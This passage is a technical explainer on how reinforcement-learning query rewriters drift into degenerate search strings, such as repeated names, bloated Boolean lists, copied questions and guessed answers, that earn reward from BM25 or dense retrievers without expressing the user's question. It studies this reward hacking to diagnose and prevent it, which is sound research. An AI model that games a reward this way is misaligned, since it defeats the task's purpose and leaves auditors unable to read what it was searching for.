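# Degenerate search queries learned by reinforcement learning against BM25 and embedding retrievers

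## How search queries are trained by reinforcement learning, and when a query counts as degenerate

In many search systems, a language model now rewrites the user's question as a search query before passing it to the retriever, which returns a ranked list of documents. Developers can train the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many queries, each query receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring queries more likely. The reward usually depends on the documents the query retrieves. Such a reward places no condition on the query's wording, so during training the model may drift towards strings that score well but no longer express what the user wanted to know.

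BM25, the standard lexical retriever, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors (embeddings) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

Take a quiz clue about a graduate of Howard University who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1993. The answer is Toni Morrison. Three possible queries are:

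- a fluent rewrite: "Which graduate of Howard University won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1993?"
- a keyword query: "graduate howard university, nobel prize literature 1993"
- a string with a repeated name: "What name howard howard university?"

The string with the repeated name is a real output from a system that Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita trained by reinforcement learning and described in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018). It led to exactly the right answer, but the dataset supplies the same 50 web snippets for a clue whatever the query, and a neural reading model picked the answer out of them. A mention of Howard University was apparently enough to steer the reading model to the right name. Two other strings from the same system, "1993?" and "Nam Nam Nam Nam Nam Nam drink" (for a clue about the margarita), scored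 zero.

That 2018 system is the clearest documented example of repetition. Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly report other patterns, such as keyword style, excess length, and clauses that name several possible intents at once, which *CoRe* (2026) describes in a video-search rewriter. Another is simply copying the question, which *SAGE* (2025) calls pervasive.

### The training loop

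In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a policy, so the model that writes the queries is called the query policy. Each training step starts with a question whose relevant documents are already marked. The policy writes one or more queries, and the retriever returns a ranked list of documents for each. A scoring program computes a reward by comparing each list with the marked documents. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make queries that earned high rewards more probable.

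Common rewards are Recall@k, the share of all relevant documents that are in the first k results, and nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents rank higher in the first ten results. Some developers combine them. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025), for example, trains its rewriter with a reward of nDCG@10 plus a weighted Recall@100.

*DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the retrieval reward as Metric(R(q′), I), where q′ is the query the policy writes, R(q′) is the list of documents that query retrieves, and I is the record of what counts as success for the question. The retrieval reward depends on the query only through R(q′), so a clear sentence and a garbled string that retrieve the same list earn the same retrieval reward. The full reward also has a format term, which checks that the output has the required structure and does not depend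 on the query's meaning either.

The policy also has no access to the retriever's internals. Nogueira and colleagues treat the search engine as a black box, so the policy learns what raises the reward only by trial and error.

The method can greatly improve recall. In *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Nogueira and Cho (2017) trained a network to pick query terms, with document recall as the reward, and achieved a relative improvement in recall of 5 to 20%. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Boolean queries for PubMed, the medical literature database. Its queries found 65.1% of the relevant publications within the first 3,000 results, compared with 10.4% for the users' original queries and 24.7% for the best earlier system.

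### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many recent systems use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The older method PPO needs a separate value function, a learned estimate of expected reward. GRPO does not need one because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it compares each output only with others from the same prompt.

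Suppose the Howard University clue has four relevant documents, the reward is Recall@10, and the policy samples the four queries below. The numbers are invented.

| Sampled query | Relevant documents found | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Howard University graduate won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Literature? | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| howard university graduate nobel literature 1993 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
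| howard howard howard nobel nobel | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| university prize winner | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.28. The fluent question found half of the relevant documents, but the update still makes it less likely because the group did better on average. The update raises the probability of the string of repeated names the most. Each update changes the probabilities only slightly, but the same kind of comparison recurs over thousands of questions. If queries with repeated names score above their group's average a little more often than below it, the model learns to repeat names regularly.

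Standard GRPO also keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning. It subtracts a KL penalty from the training objective, rather than from the reward itself, and this penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. An ordinary language model gives "howard howard howard" a low probability, so the penalty indirectly discourages strange queries. Some developers of retrieval systems omit the penalty. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), for example, drops it on the ground that it hinders further optimisation.

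### When a query counts as degenerate

A query is degenerate if it no longer expresses the question but still earns reward because of a property of the retriever or the reward. A senseless query that earns no reward is not degenerate, and training will tend to weed it out. An odd-looking query that still expresses the question is also not degenerate, and may be exactly what works best with the retriever.

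*QREF* (2026) uses "degenerate" more narrowly, for rewrites that produce empty or malformed search results, and penalises the policy for queries that return nothing. The degenerate queries discussed here are harder to catch because they return good results. A policy that copies the question unchanged can also score well if the retriever is already strong. Copying defeats the purpose of the training, but the query still expresses the question, so it falls outside the definition used here.

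A bare keyword list can be the right input for BM25, which ignores grammar and word order, so its form alone doesn't make it degenerate. *QUESTER* (Satouf, Zong and colleagues, 2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model, QueStER, to write such lists, using a prompt that asks for unique single-word keywords. The policy samples ten candidates for each of 96,000 training questions, and GRPO compares their rewards. The KL weight is zero to encourage exploration. The reward is a smoothed nDCG, computed from a stronger ranking model's relevance scores because the dataset's own labels come from user clicks and often mark only one document as relevant. With labels that sparse, all ten candidates could score zero, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

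Across 15 test collections, BM25's average nDCG@10 (here on a scale of 100) was 40.2 with the plain question and 45.5 with QueStER's keywords. When the same language model rewrote the questions without reinforcement learning, the score was 33.9, lower than with the plain question.

One of QueStER's examples falls near the line between a useful query and a degenerate one. From the query "veggie chicken", the model produced a dozen short phrases about recipes, salads and meat substitutes. In the merged query, "chicken" counts 12 times, "vegetable" 6 times and "veggie" 5 times, although the prompt had asked for unique keywords. Satouf and colleagues present this as a richer query. That view is reasonable because a repeated word carries more weight in BM25, and anyone who reads the phrases can see roughly what they are about. *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers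 and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work that took a similar view, treating rewritten queries as machine-to-machine translation and therefore accepting repetition.

On that view only the results count, but a high reward can have two explanations. The policy may have adapted to the retriever by learning to phrase the question in a form that suits it, or it may have found something to exploit, so that its queries no longer express the question. Three tests help to tell adaptation from exploitation.

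### Three tests

One way to test whether a reader can recover the question from a query is to show someone the query alone, ask what the user wanted to know, and compare the reply with the original question. The keyword query about the Nobel Prize passes easily. From "What name howard howard university?" most people would guess that the user wanted to know where the university got its name. *WeFair* (2026) notes that a faithful rewording can fail an exact match, so the comparison has to be based on meaning.

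Whether a query is degenerate also depends on the user's purpose, not only on the topic. In *WeFair*'s example, a user of a short-video service searches for "crepe cake", and their recent history suggests they want videos of people eating. Adding "eating videos" to the query serves that user, while adding "how to make" stays on topic but changes the task. By this standard, QueStER's chicken query is acceptable with a reservation, since the user never mentioned recipes.

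A swap test runs learned queries on a different retriever, with questions and documents unchanged. A query that expresses the question should keep some of its value, whereas a trick that depends on one retriever's scoring should lose it. Failing the test proves less than passing it, because a query can fail without exploiting any retriever. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, rewrites by GPT-3.5 raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 44.2 to 55.0 but cut a dense retriever's from 82.5 to 64.5. GPT-3.5 was not trained against either retriever in this comparison, so exploitation cannot explain the loss. Jiang and colleagues attribute such losses to rewrites that stray from the patterns the dense retriever was trained on.

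A gain on the training reward may not carry over to a measure that wasn't used in training. In *GRAPE* (2025), when the reward was the retriever's raw similarity score, average similarity rose during training while Recall@1 steadily fell. The gain did carry over for Nogueira and colleagues, who report that a policy with Recall@40 as its reward also raised mean average precision, which depends on the order of all the results, from 8.2 to 15.9 on a collection of quiz questions. However, both measures use the same relevance labels, so any flaw in the labels would affect both. QueStER offers stronger evidence because its training labels came from a ranking model, and nDCG@10 still rose from 50.6 to 63.1 on questions from a 2019 retrieval competition with relevance labels from human assessors.

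The reader test shows whether the query still expresses the question, and the other two tests give evidence about where the reward came from. A query is clearly degenerate if it fails the reader test and also loses its gain on another retriever or another measure. Queries that contain the model's guess at the answer are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues found that their policy had put its own knowledge of the answer into 41.5% of its queries for TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and that performance dropped markedly once they removed it. A query that only names the guessed answer, such as "Toni Morrison", fails badly whenever the guess is wrong. When the guess is right, it would probably work on any retriever, so the swap test would not detect a problem. It still fits the definition of degenerate, since it gives a reader no hint of the question and earns its reward because the scoring program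 counts documents that contain the answer.

### Who bears the cost

A degenerate query that retrieves the right documents does little harm if nobody reads the queries and the retriever never changes, but often someone does read them or the retriever does change.

Some services show users the query that the system ran, so that they can check or correct it. Satouf and colleagues count this among the advantages of written queries and name law, patents and medicine as fields where it matters. A patent searcher can't do this without being able to tell what a query was meant to find. Similarly, an AI agent may run dozens of searches on the way to one answer, and someone auditing it would naturally read its queries to see what it was trying to find out, but would learn very little from a query like "Howard howard university".

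With QueStER, a developer can retrain the language model without rebuilding the document index. But an operator who replaces BM25 with a dense retriever may have to retrain the language model, because it learned to write queries for BM25.

### Query drift in the older sense

In a trained policy, query drift means that the queries move away from the wording and meaning of the questions over the course of training. Information retrieval has long used the term for a different problem, which arises in pseudo-relevance feedback. There, a system runs the user's query once, assumes that the top few documents are relevant, and adds words from them to the query, which can pull the search off topic. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a textbook section, gives the example of a query about copper mines. If the top documents all concern mines in Chile, the expanded query may drift towards documents on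 Chile. Satouf and colleagues cite *Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, 1998) for the problem, and *LoL* (2022) lists seven families of remedies.

Drift in the older sense occurs when irrelevant feedback documents change a single query at search time. It makes the results worse, so ordinary evaluation can expose it. A policy's drift comes from the reward and builds up over many updates, during which the measured results may improve. Some of the older remedies have counterparts for this kind of drift, such as giving the original query more weight or adding a regularisation term to the training objective. Choosing better feedback documents, another remedy in *LoL*, cannot help a policy that doesn't use feedback documents.

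## Working out which strings BM25 and dense retrievers reward

BM25 scores documents with a short formula, so a developer can work out on paper how changing a query will affect the ranking. A dense retriever scores them with a neural network, so the developer mostly has to run the changed query and measure the effect.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 has several versions. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a widely used one, which adds up one product for each distinct word t in the query:

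score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × [(k1 + 1) · tf / (tf + k1 · L)] × [(k3 + 1) · qtf / (k3 + qtf)]

The inverse document frequency, IDF(t), weights a word by its rarity. It equals log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of 2.2.

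In the first bracket, tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L compares the document's length with the average: L = 1 − b + b × (length / average length). The parameter b sets how much length matters, and at b = 0 it has no effect. The parameter k1 sets how quickly further occurrences stop adding to the score. Pyserini, a toolkit that many retrieval researchers use, defaults to k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

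In the second bracket, qtf is the number of times the word occurs in the query, and k3 does for the query what k1 does for the document.

Under BM25, a query policy loses almost nothing by dropping "which", "the" and "of". A query word that a document lacks doesn't change that document's score, so a wrong guess does harm only when irrelevant documents contain the guessed word. The policy therefore has an incentive to write long lists of words that the relevant documents might contain, especially rare ones.

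For BM25, the words in the query still have to match words in the document. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* that BM25 can be sensitive to a difference as small as that between "carryforward" and "carryforwards". The degree of sensitivity depends on the analyser, which turns raw text into index words. The English analyser in Apache Lucene, the open-source search library underneath Pyserini, lowercases words, removes very common ones and strips endings, so it should treat both forms as the same word.

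Anyone counting repeated words in a policy's output should do so after stemming. QueStER's "veggie chicken" query contains "vegetable" six times by its developers' count, but it also contains "vegetables", which an index that strips word endings would count as a seventh.

### Repetition in a document and repetition in a query

With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0, the first bracket equals 1 for a word that occurs once in a document, 1.38 for two occurrences, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten. It stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. Search researchers call this saturation. A document therefore gains little from repeating a word many times.

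Most current software applies no such limit to the query. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues explain that the second bracket equals 1 regardless of the word's count when k3 = 0, and equals the count itself when k3 is infinite. Lucene and Anserini, a research toolkit built on Lucene, use the plain count by default, so a word that occurs twice in the query adds twice as much to the score.

In Apache Lucene's source code, a plain query becomes a list of optional clauses, one per word. Before searching, Lucene merges duplicate clauses and adds up their weights, so repeating a word gives it more weight. By default, Lucene raises an error only above 1,024 clauses, so a policy could repeat words many times before the query failed. Pyserini does not change this behaviour. According to its *Usage of the Query Builder API*, sending the string "hubble space telescope" is exactly the same as building a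 bag-of-words query from three separate terms.

Some engines do limit repetition. Turnbull (2026) reports that the search engine Terrier sets k3 to 8, so a word given twice counts 1.8 times. By the same formula, the 12 occurrences of "chicken" in QueStER's query would count 12 times in Lucene and 5.4 times in Terrier. Turnbull adds that older papers recommend values of 100 to 1,000, which "immediately saturates". That seems to be a mistake, because at k3 = 100 a word given twice counts 1.98 times, which is almost no saturation.

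### A worked example with two documents

Suppose k1 = 1.2 and b = 0, and the rarity weights are 4 for "gandhi" and 3 for "peace". Document A contains "gandhi" once and never mentions "peace". Document B contains "peace" three times and never mentions "gandhi". With plain counting of query words, the scores are:

| Query | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gandhi peace | 4.0 | 4.71 | B |
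| gandhi gandhi peace | 8.0 | 4.71 | A |
| gandhi peace gandhi peace | 8.0 | 9.43 | B |

If A is the relevant document, the second query gets a higher ranking reward than the first, and GRPO will make that query more likely. If B is relevant, the repetition lowers the reward. Repeating the whole query doubles both scores but keeps their order, so it doesn't change a reward that depends only on order. Repetition can raise such a reward only when it gives some words more weight relative to others.

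Repeating a word in the query can be legitimate. BM25 sets each word's rarity weight from the collection alone, regardless of what the user cares about, and repetition is the simplest way to correct that weight in a plain string. The policy could also rank A first by dropping "peace", but then it couldn't use "peace" to choose among the documents that mention Gandhi.

The policy could learn in this way to repeat names on every question, including those where repetition does harm. This could happen if the rarity weights undervalue names on average, compared with what the relevance labels reward.

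A moderate k3 would not remove the incentive. With Terrier's setting, A scores 7.2 for "gandhi gandhi peace" and still ranks first. A ranks first for any k3 above about 0.43, so only an engine that nearly ignores repeated query words would keep B on top.

A stronger measure is query-side BM25 (BM25Q), the baseline used in BRIGHT, a benchmark of long queries that require reasoning. It applies BM25's saturation and length adjustment to the query as well as the document, and it squares the rarity weight. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that BM25Q raised average nDCG@10 (on a scale of 100) from 13.7 to 14.8 on BRIGHT, but lowered it from 35.1 to 34.3 across 75 tasks from six groups of benchmarks.

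In the Gandhi example, with b = 0, doubling "gandhi" under BM25Q raises A's score by 38% instead of 100%. But A already leads by 16 to 14.1 for the plain query "gandhi peace" because of the squared weights. Training against BM25Q would probably produce queries with less repetition and more rare words.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also found that the two versions score almost identically on BRIGHT queries of fewer than 16 tokens. The BRIGHT queries are forum posts, coding problems and mathematics questions, which seldom repeat a word when they are short. A trained policy's short queries might repeat a word several times, so the finding may not carry over to them.

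### When repeating the whole query can pay

Satouf and colleagues wanted QueStER's reward to respond to small improvements, even ones too small to swap two documents. They therefore treated each BM25 score as slightly uncertain and computed the probability that document i ranks above document j as σ((s_i − s_j) / ν), where s_i and s_j are the two scores, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ν is a smoothing parameter, which they set to 0.5.

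As a side effect, the reward also depends on the size of the scores. In the Gandhi example, "gandhi peace" puts B ahead of A by 0.71 points, which gives B a probability of 0.81 of ranking first. Repeating the whole query doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.95. The ranking stays the same, but the reward rises if B is relevant and falls if A is. A policy could therefore increase its reward by repeating the whole query on questions where it already ranks the right documents first.

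The effect of repeating words follows from the formula, but it's unclear whether it influenced QueStER. Satouf and colleagues tested seven variations of their method, but none removed repeated words from the queries, so the experiments don't show how much of QueStER's improvement came from word choice and how much from repetition. QueStER also generates at most 64 tokens, which limits how often it can repeat words. A developer could test the effect of repetition by removing duplicate words from the learned queries, running them again and comparing the scores.

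### How a dense retriever combines words

A dense retriever splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network computes a vector for each token, and pooling combines these into a single vector for the whole text. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. Another common method keeps only the vector of a marker token at the start of the text, which training has turned into a kind of summary. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared six retrievers in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. The two versions of Contriever use mean pooling, and the other four retrievers use the marker token.

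A simplified example with mean pooling shows how repetition could affect retrieval. Suppose a user asks who founded Howard University. Let every mention of the university (the entity) have the vector (1, 0) and every mention of founding (the relation) have the vector (0, 1). The collection has a general page about the university at (1, 0) and a page that answers the question at (0.6, 0.8). The retriever ranks pages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

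| Mentions in the query | Query vector | Similarity to generic page | Similarity to answering page |
|---|---|---|---|
| entity once, relation once | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| entity twice, relation once | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| entity three times, relation once | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When the query mentions each once, the answering page ranks first by a wide margin. A second mention of the university ties the two pages, and a third puts the generic page first. Repeating the whole query doesn't change the similarity scores in this example, because the average stays the same.

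So if the labels mark only the answering page as relevant, repeating the university's name lowers the reward, and repeating the relation would raise it. With a query that mentions founding three times and the university once, the answering page scores 0.95 and the generic page 0.32, a much wider margin than the balanced query gives. If the labels count any page about the university as relevant, repeating its name raises the reward.

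This is only an illustration, since in a real retriever the vector of each token depends on the tokens around it. The second "howard" in "howard howard university" gets a different vector from the first, and both differ from the vector of "Howard" in a normal sentence. If the retriever uses the vector of a marker token instead of an average, there is no average for the repeated word to shift. The effect of repetition has to be measured separately for each retriever, and it may differ between names.

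Real embeddings can also change in response to text that carries no meaning. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used Diver, a retriever for reasoning-heavy questions, to embed the same mathematics document in two software pipelines. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings was 0.9998, but it dropped to 0.87 when one pipeline removed the whitespace at the end of the document. This would not change a BM25 score, because the analyser discards whitespace. The comparison used a single document rather than a query, but if queries are as sensitive, a policy could earn reward through spacing or punctuation that a human reader would overlook.

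### What tests of dense retrievers have found

To test what dense retrievers prefer, Fayyaz and colleagues used a dataset that labels individual facts in Wikipedia articles. They turned facts into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Each test had 250 questions. They compared the scores within each pair using a t-statistic, which measures how consistent a preference is, but not how much it would change a ranking. Values above about 2 are statistically significant here.

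Most of these tests varied the documents and kept the question fixed:

- Repetition: retrievers gave higher scores to documents that mentioned the person or thing in the question more often, even when the extra mentions had nothing to do with the answer. This preference was weaker than the others.
- Brevity: the sentence with the answer scored higher alone than with the rest of the article after it.
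- Position: the same sentence scored lower when it stood further down in the document.

The preferences did much more harm in combination. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote short documents that opened with the name twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned the name but not the answer. The competing document had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Dragon+, one of the best retrievers in the comparison, scored the document with the answer higher in only 1.2% of pairs. The best result was 8.0%, from ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model. The pairs were extreme by design, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary searches go wrong.

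These tests used normal questions and repeated names only in the documents, so none of this directly shows that a dense retriever rewards repeated names in a query. Still, the retrievers favoured pages full of the name over pages with the answer. If repeating the name in the query pulls its vector further towards the name, as in the simplified example, the problem would get worse. A policy would then gain more from adding words about the relation than from mentioning the name again. This prediction still has to be tested, and it might not hold for a retriever with marker-token pooling.

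The test of literal matching is more useful for query writing, because it also varied the query. Many things in the dataset have a short and a long name, such as "NYC" and "New York City". When the document used the short name, a question with the short name scored higher than one with the long name, with t-statistics of 4.6 for a fine-tuned Contriever and 9.0 for Dragon+. When the document used the long name, the question with the long name scored higher, with t-statistics of 22.0 and 13.4. The results for short names are cleaner evidence because, as Fayyaz and colleagues point out, long names consist of several tokens, so some of their advantage may come from repeated overlap.

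A policy trained against a dense retriever can therefore gain by writing names the way the documents do. This would normally count as adaptation rather than exploitation, since a reader who sees "New York City" in place of "NYC" can still tell what the user wanted. Larger changes of style would normally count as adaptation too, for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues found that policies trained against BM25 wrote keywords, while those trained against Contriever wrote statements or short passages in the style of its documents.

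### What happens to AND, OR and NOT

Policies sometimes write Boolean operators because their training text contains many examples of them. The operators' effect depends on the software between the policy and the index.

Lucene's query parser executes Boolean operators. According to Apache Lucene's *Package org.apache.lucene.queryparser.classic*, AND requires both words to be in the document, OR requires at least one, and NOT excludes documents containing the word after it. The operators must be in capitals, and the parser joins words with OR if there is no operator between them. It also accepts explicit weights, so "gandhi^2 peace" gives "gandhi" double weight, which should have the same effect as writing the word twice. PubMed also executes Boolean operators, which is why Jiang and colleagues could train a policy to write them.

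A bag-of-words index skips the parser and sends the whole string to the analyser. Lucene's English analyser first puts "AND" in lower case and then deletes it, since "and", "or" and "not" are all on its list of common words to remove. For the two documents in the Gandhi example, the results would be:

| Query | Engine that executes operators | Bag-of-words index with this analyser |
|---|---|---|
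| gandhi OR peace | B, then A | B, then A |
| gandhi AND peace | nothing | B, then A |
| gandhi NOT peace | A | B, then A |

The last row is the most misleading to a person reading the query. In the bag-of-words index, the word "peace" in "gandhi NOT peace" raises the score of documents about peace, so one of them ranks first even though the query appears to exclude them.

Other analysers keep the operators as ordinary words. Elasticsearch, a search engine built on Lucene, offers both kinds of processing. Elastic's *Match query* describes its usual full-text search, which joins all the words with OR; the developer can change this to AND only through a separate setting. The default analyser lowercases text and, according to Elastic's documentation, removes no common words, so an "AND" in the query becomes a search for the word "and". Nearly every English document contains "and", so it hardly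 affects the ranking. "NOT" could matter a little more, because fewer documents contain "not", and those that do get a small bonus.

Elasticsearch also has a search mode that executes operators. Elastic's *Query string query* warns that this mode returns an error for invalid syntax and advises against using it for search boxes. A query with an unclosed bracket, perhaps because the policy ran out of tokens, could fail completely.

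A bag-of-words index that deletes operators returns the same documents for "gandhi AND peace" and "gandhi peace", so operators that the model wrote before training may remain. Boolean fragments in the output therefore don't necessarily come from the reward. They are harmless with this kind of index, but in an engine that executes operators, a single AND can eliminate every result.

An engine that executes operators can also unfairly lower the reward for fluent questions. In Lucene's query parser, a question mark inside or after a word is a wildcard that stands for a single character. If the training code sends the parser "Which graduate of Howard University won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1993?", the last term matches only "1993" followed by one more character, so it misses "1993" itself. The question loses one of its most useful words, which a keyword query without punctuation would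 keep. The policy would then learn to avoid questions because of how the parser treats question marks, regardless of how well the questions describe what the user wants.

Lucene's documentation says that the parser is meant for text that people type and advises developers to build program-generated queries through the programming interface. A developer who uses the parser anyway can put a backslash before each special character to make the parser treat it as ordinary text. Logging the parsed query, which Lucene can print in readable form, also helps because it shows whether an AND became an operator, an ordinary word or nothing.

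## Choosing a reward and finding what it leaves unpunished

The retriever determines which documents a query returns, but the reward determines whether the policy learns to write more queries like it. A string of repeated names might earn the maximum score under one reward and nothing under another. The table lists five rewards that developers have used and strings that can score well under each. "Observed" means researchers have found such strings in a model's output. "Inferred" means the risk follows from how the reward works, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

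| Reward | String that can win | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@k at great depth | long lists of alternatives | observed |
| nDCG@10 | a copy of the question | observed |
| nDCG@10 | a repeated name | one published example |
| Answer string in the results | the guessed answer | observed |
| Answer string in the results | a word that occurs everywhere | inferred |
| Correct final answer | vague or redundant searches beside a useful one | observed |
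| Correct final answer | senseless searches beside a useful one | inferred |
| Expected entities in the results | a list of guessed names | inferred |

### Recall at great depth

Developers reward deep recall in tasks where missing a document is a serious problem, such as systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a medical question. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepRetrieval's PubMed model for this task. Each of the 12,801 training questions includes a patient group, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and the papers the review cited count as relevant. The model is prompted to reason first and then write a query with Boolean operators and brackets, and PubMed runs the query.

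For PubMed, the retrieval reward depends on recall within the first 3,000 results. A query earns 0.1 points for recall of at least 5%, 0.5 for 10%, 1 for 30%, 3 for 40%, 4 for 50% and 5 for 70%. Recall below 5% is penalized 3.5 points.

The steps in the reward probably also affect how broad the policy makes its queries. Above 70% recall, it gains nothing by broadening a query further. On hard questions, though, a broad query is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, because raising recall from 4% to 5% is worth 3.6 points, while raising it from 60% to 70% is worth one.

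Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Its recall rose from 6.59% to 65.07%, while a version that wrote its queries without first reasoning reached 51.90%.

Much of this gain looks like adaptation. One test question is whether the drug desmopressin reduces the need for blood transfusions around surgery, and 27 papers count as relevant. GPT-4o joined three terms with AND and found 4 of the papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added alternatives with OR, including the drug's other name, DDAVP, and found 20. DeepRetrieval's query also contains both names, and it searches for randomised controlled trials, which the user hadn't mentioned but which reviews of treatments often require. A reader could still work out roughly what the user wanted from the query.

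The version without reasoning failed differently, with queries that kept getting longer during training. Jiang and colleagues sampled its most common rewarded queries and found that they were long and wordy at step 400 and repeated terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times by step 600. Testing the model at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours instead of one, so the researchers stopped its training early. Some of the gap between 51.90% and 65.07% may therefore come from shorter training.

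Jiang and colleagues think that early rewards for long queries taught this version to expand queries indiscriminately, while reasoning led the other models to write well-structured queries from the start. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because the Qwen model with reasoning wrote much longer queries than a Llama model of similar size and reached similar recall.

The repetition probably didn't raise the reward. An engine that executes operators returns the same papers for "ovarian atrophy OR ovarian atrophy" as for "ovarian atrophy", whereas in BM25 a second mention adds weight. But repetition didn't lower the reward either, as long as the output stayed within its limit of 500 tokens. Adding a new term after an OR could raise the reward, because it can only add papers to the results, and some of those may be relevant.

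Recall measured at a deep cutoff hardly penalises a query for retrieving irrelevant papers along with the relevant ones. In this invented example, 50 papers are relevant to a question and the policy tries three queries. The fifth column applies DeepRetrieval's reward steps.

| Query | Results | Relevant papers found | Recall | Reward | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 40 | 20 | 40% | 3 | 50% | 0.41 |
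| moderate | 200 | 30 | 60% | 4 | 15% | 0.46 |
| bloated | 3,000 | 35 | 70% | 5 | 1.2% | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of results that are relevant. The bloated query has higher recall, but it returns five more relevant papers along with 2,795 more irrelevant ones. Someone screening the results would read about 86 papers for each relevant one, compared with fewer than 7 for the moderate query.

Low precision is normal in systematic reviews. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) lists a precision of 3.4% and a recall of 72.4% for manual queries, which means reading about 29 papers for each relevant one. The bloated query requires roughly three times as much reading per relevant paper. A reviewer who must not miss anything might still prefer it to the moderate query, but it would be useless to a user who wants a few good papers.

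Satouf and colleagues write that a reward should capture a query's efficiency as well as its effectiveness. A simple way to do this is to reward a mixture of precision (P) and recall (R). The last column of the table shows F3, 10PR / (9P + R), which gives recall more weight. The moderate query has the highest F3, and the bloated one scores far lower. The more common F1, 2PR / (P + R), would rank the narrow query first, even though that query misses 60% of the relevant papers.

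Evidence from other tasks suggests that such a change would help but not fully solve the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that match the points in human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and benchmark results fell as the training reward rose. With an F1-based reward, the model later learned to repeat identical critiques. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words because each extra word raised the chance of a match. Its developers added a length penalty.

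An F3 reward for search has a similar gap. It depends only on the results, so it would penalise a query for returning too many papers but not for containing "ovarian atrophy" twenty times.

### nDCG@10

If only one document is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1 / log2(rank + 1) for the top ten places and 0 below them, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. A bloated query usually scores badly because irrelevant documents push the relevant one down. But a query can leave out much of the question and still score 1 if it ranks the relevant document first.

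Jiang and colleagues give an example from FEVER, where the task is to find the page that supports or refutes a claim. For the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed", the relevant document is the Wikipedia page on Ron Dennis. With the claim itself as the query, BM25 returned pages about unemployment and scored 0. GPT-4o's query gave the name once, followed by nine ways of describing someone without a job, and also scored 0. DeepRetrieval's query, which scored 1, began "Ron Dennis IS-A person AND Ron Dennis IS-A employed", then repeated this after an OR with "unemployed" at the end.

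The BM25 formula probably explains this. If the index removed common words, as Pyserini's does by default, "IS-A" and the operators disappeared, leaving "ron" and "dennis" four times each, "person" twice, and "employed" and "unemployed" once each. The name then carried four times as much weight relative to "unemployed" as in the plain claim. A reader could still guess that someone wanted to know whether Ron Dennis has a job, so the query isn't degenerate. But the same repetition would probably find the page for almost any claim about Ron Dennis, and the reward doesn't encourage the policy to keep the rest of the claim.

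*SAGE* reports that, in a reproduction of DeepRetrieval's method, copying the question was also rewarded when the retriever was strong. DeepRetrieval's own prompts for dense retrievers include an instruction to return the original query if no expansion would help. For "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" the trained model returned the question unchanged and kept the question's original score of 0.88, while GPT-4o's expanded version scored 0.

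To avoid too many zero scores, Jiang and colleagues computed nDCG over the first 3,000 results during training and over the first ten for evaluation. This makes the training reward more like deep recall. With one relevant document, moving it from outside the list to rank 3,000 adds 0.09 to the score, nearly as much as moving it from tenth place to fifth. A policy might then add loosely related terms to the query to get the document onto the list. This risk is inferred from the formula, and a smaller cutoff, such as 100, would reduce it only slightly, because a document at rank 100 still scores 0.15.

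### Answer strings and guessed answers

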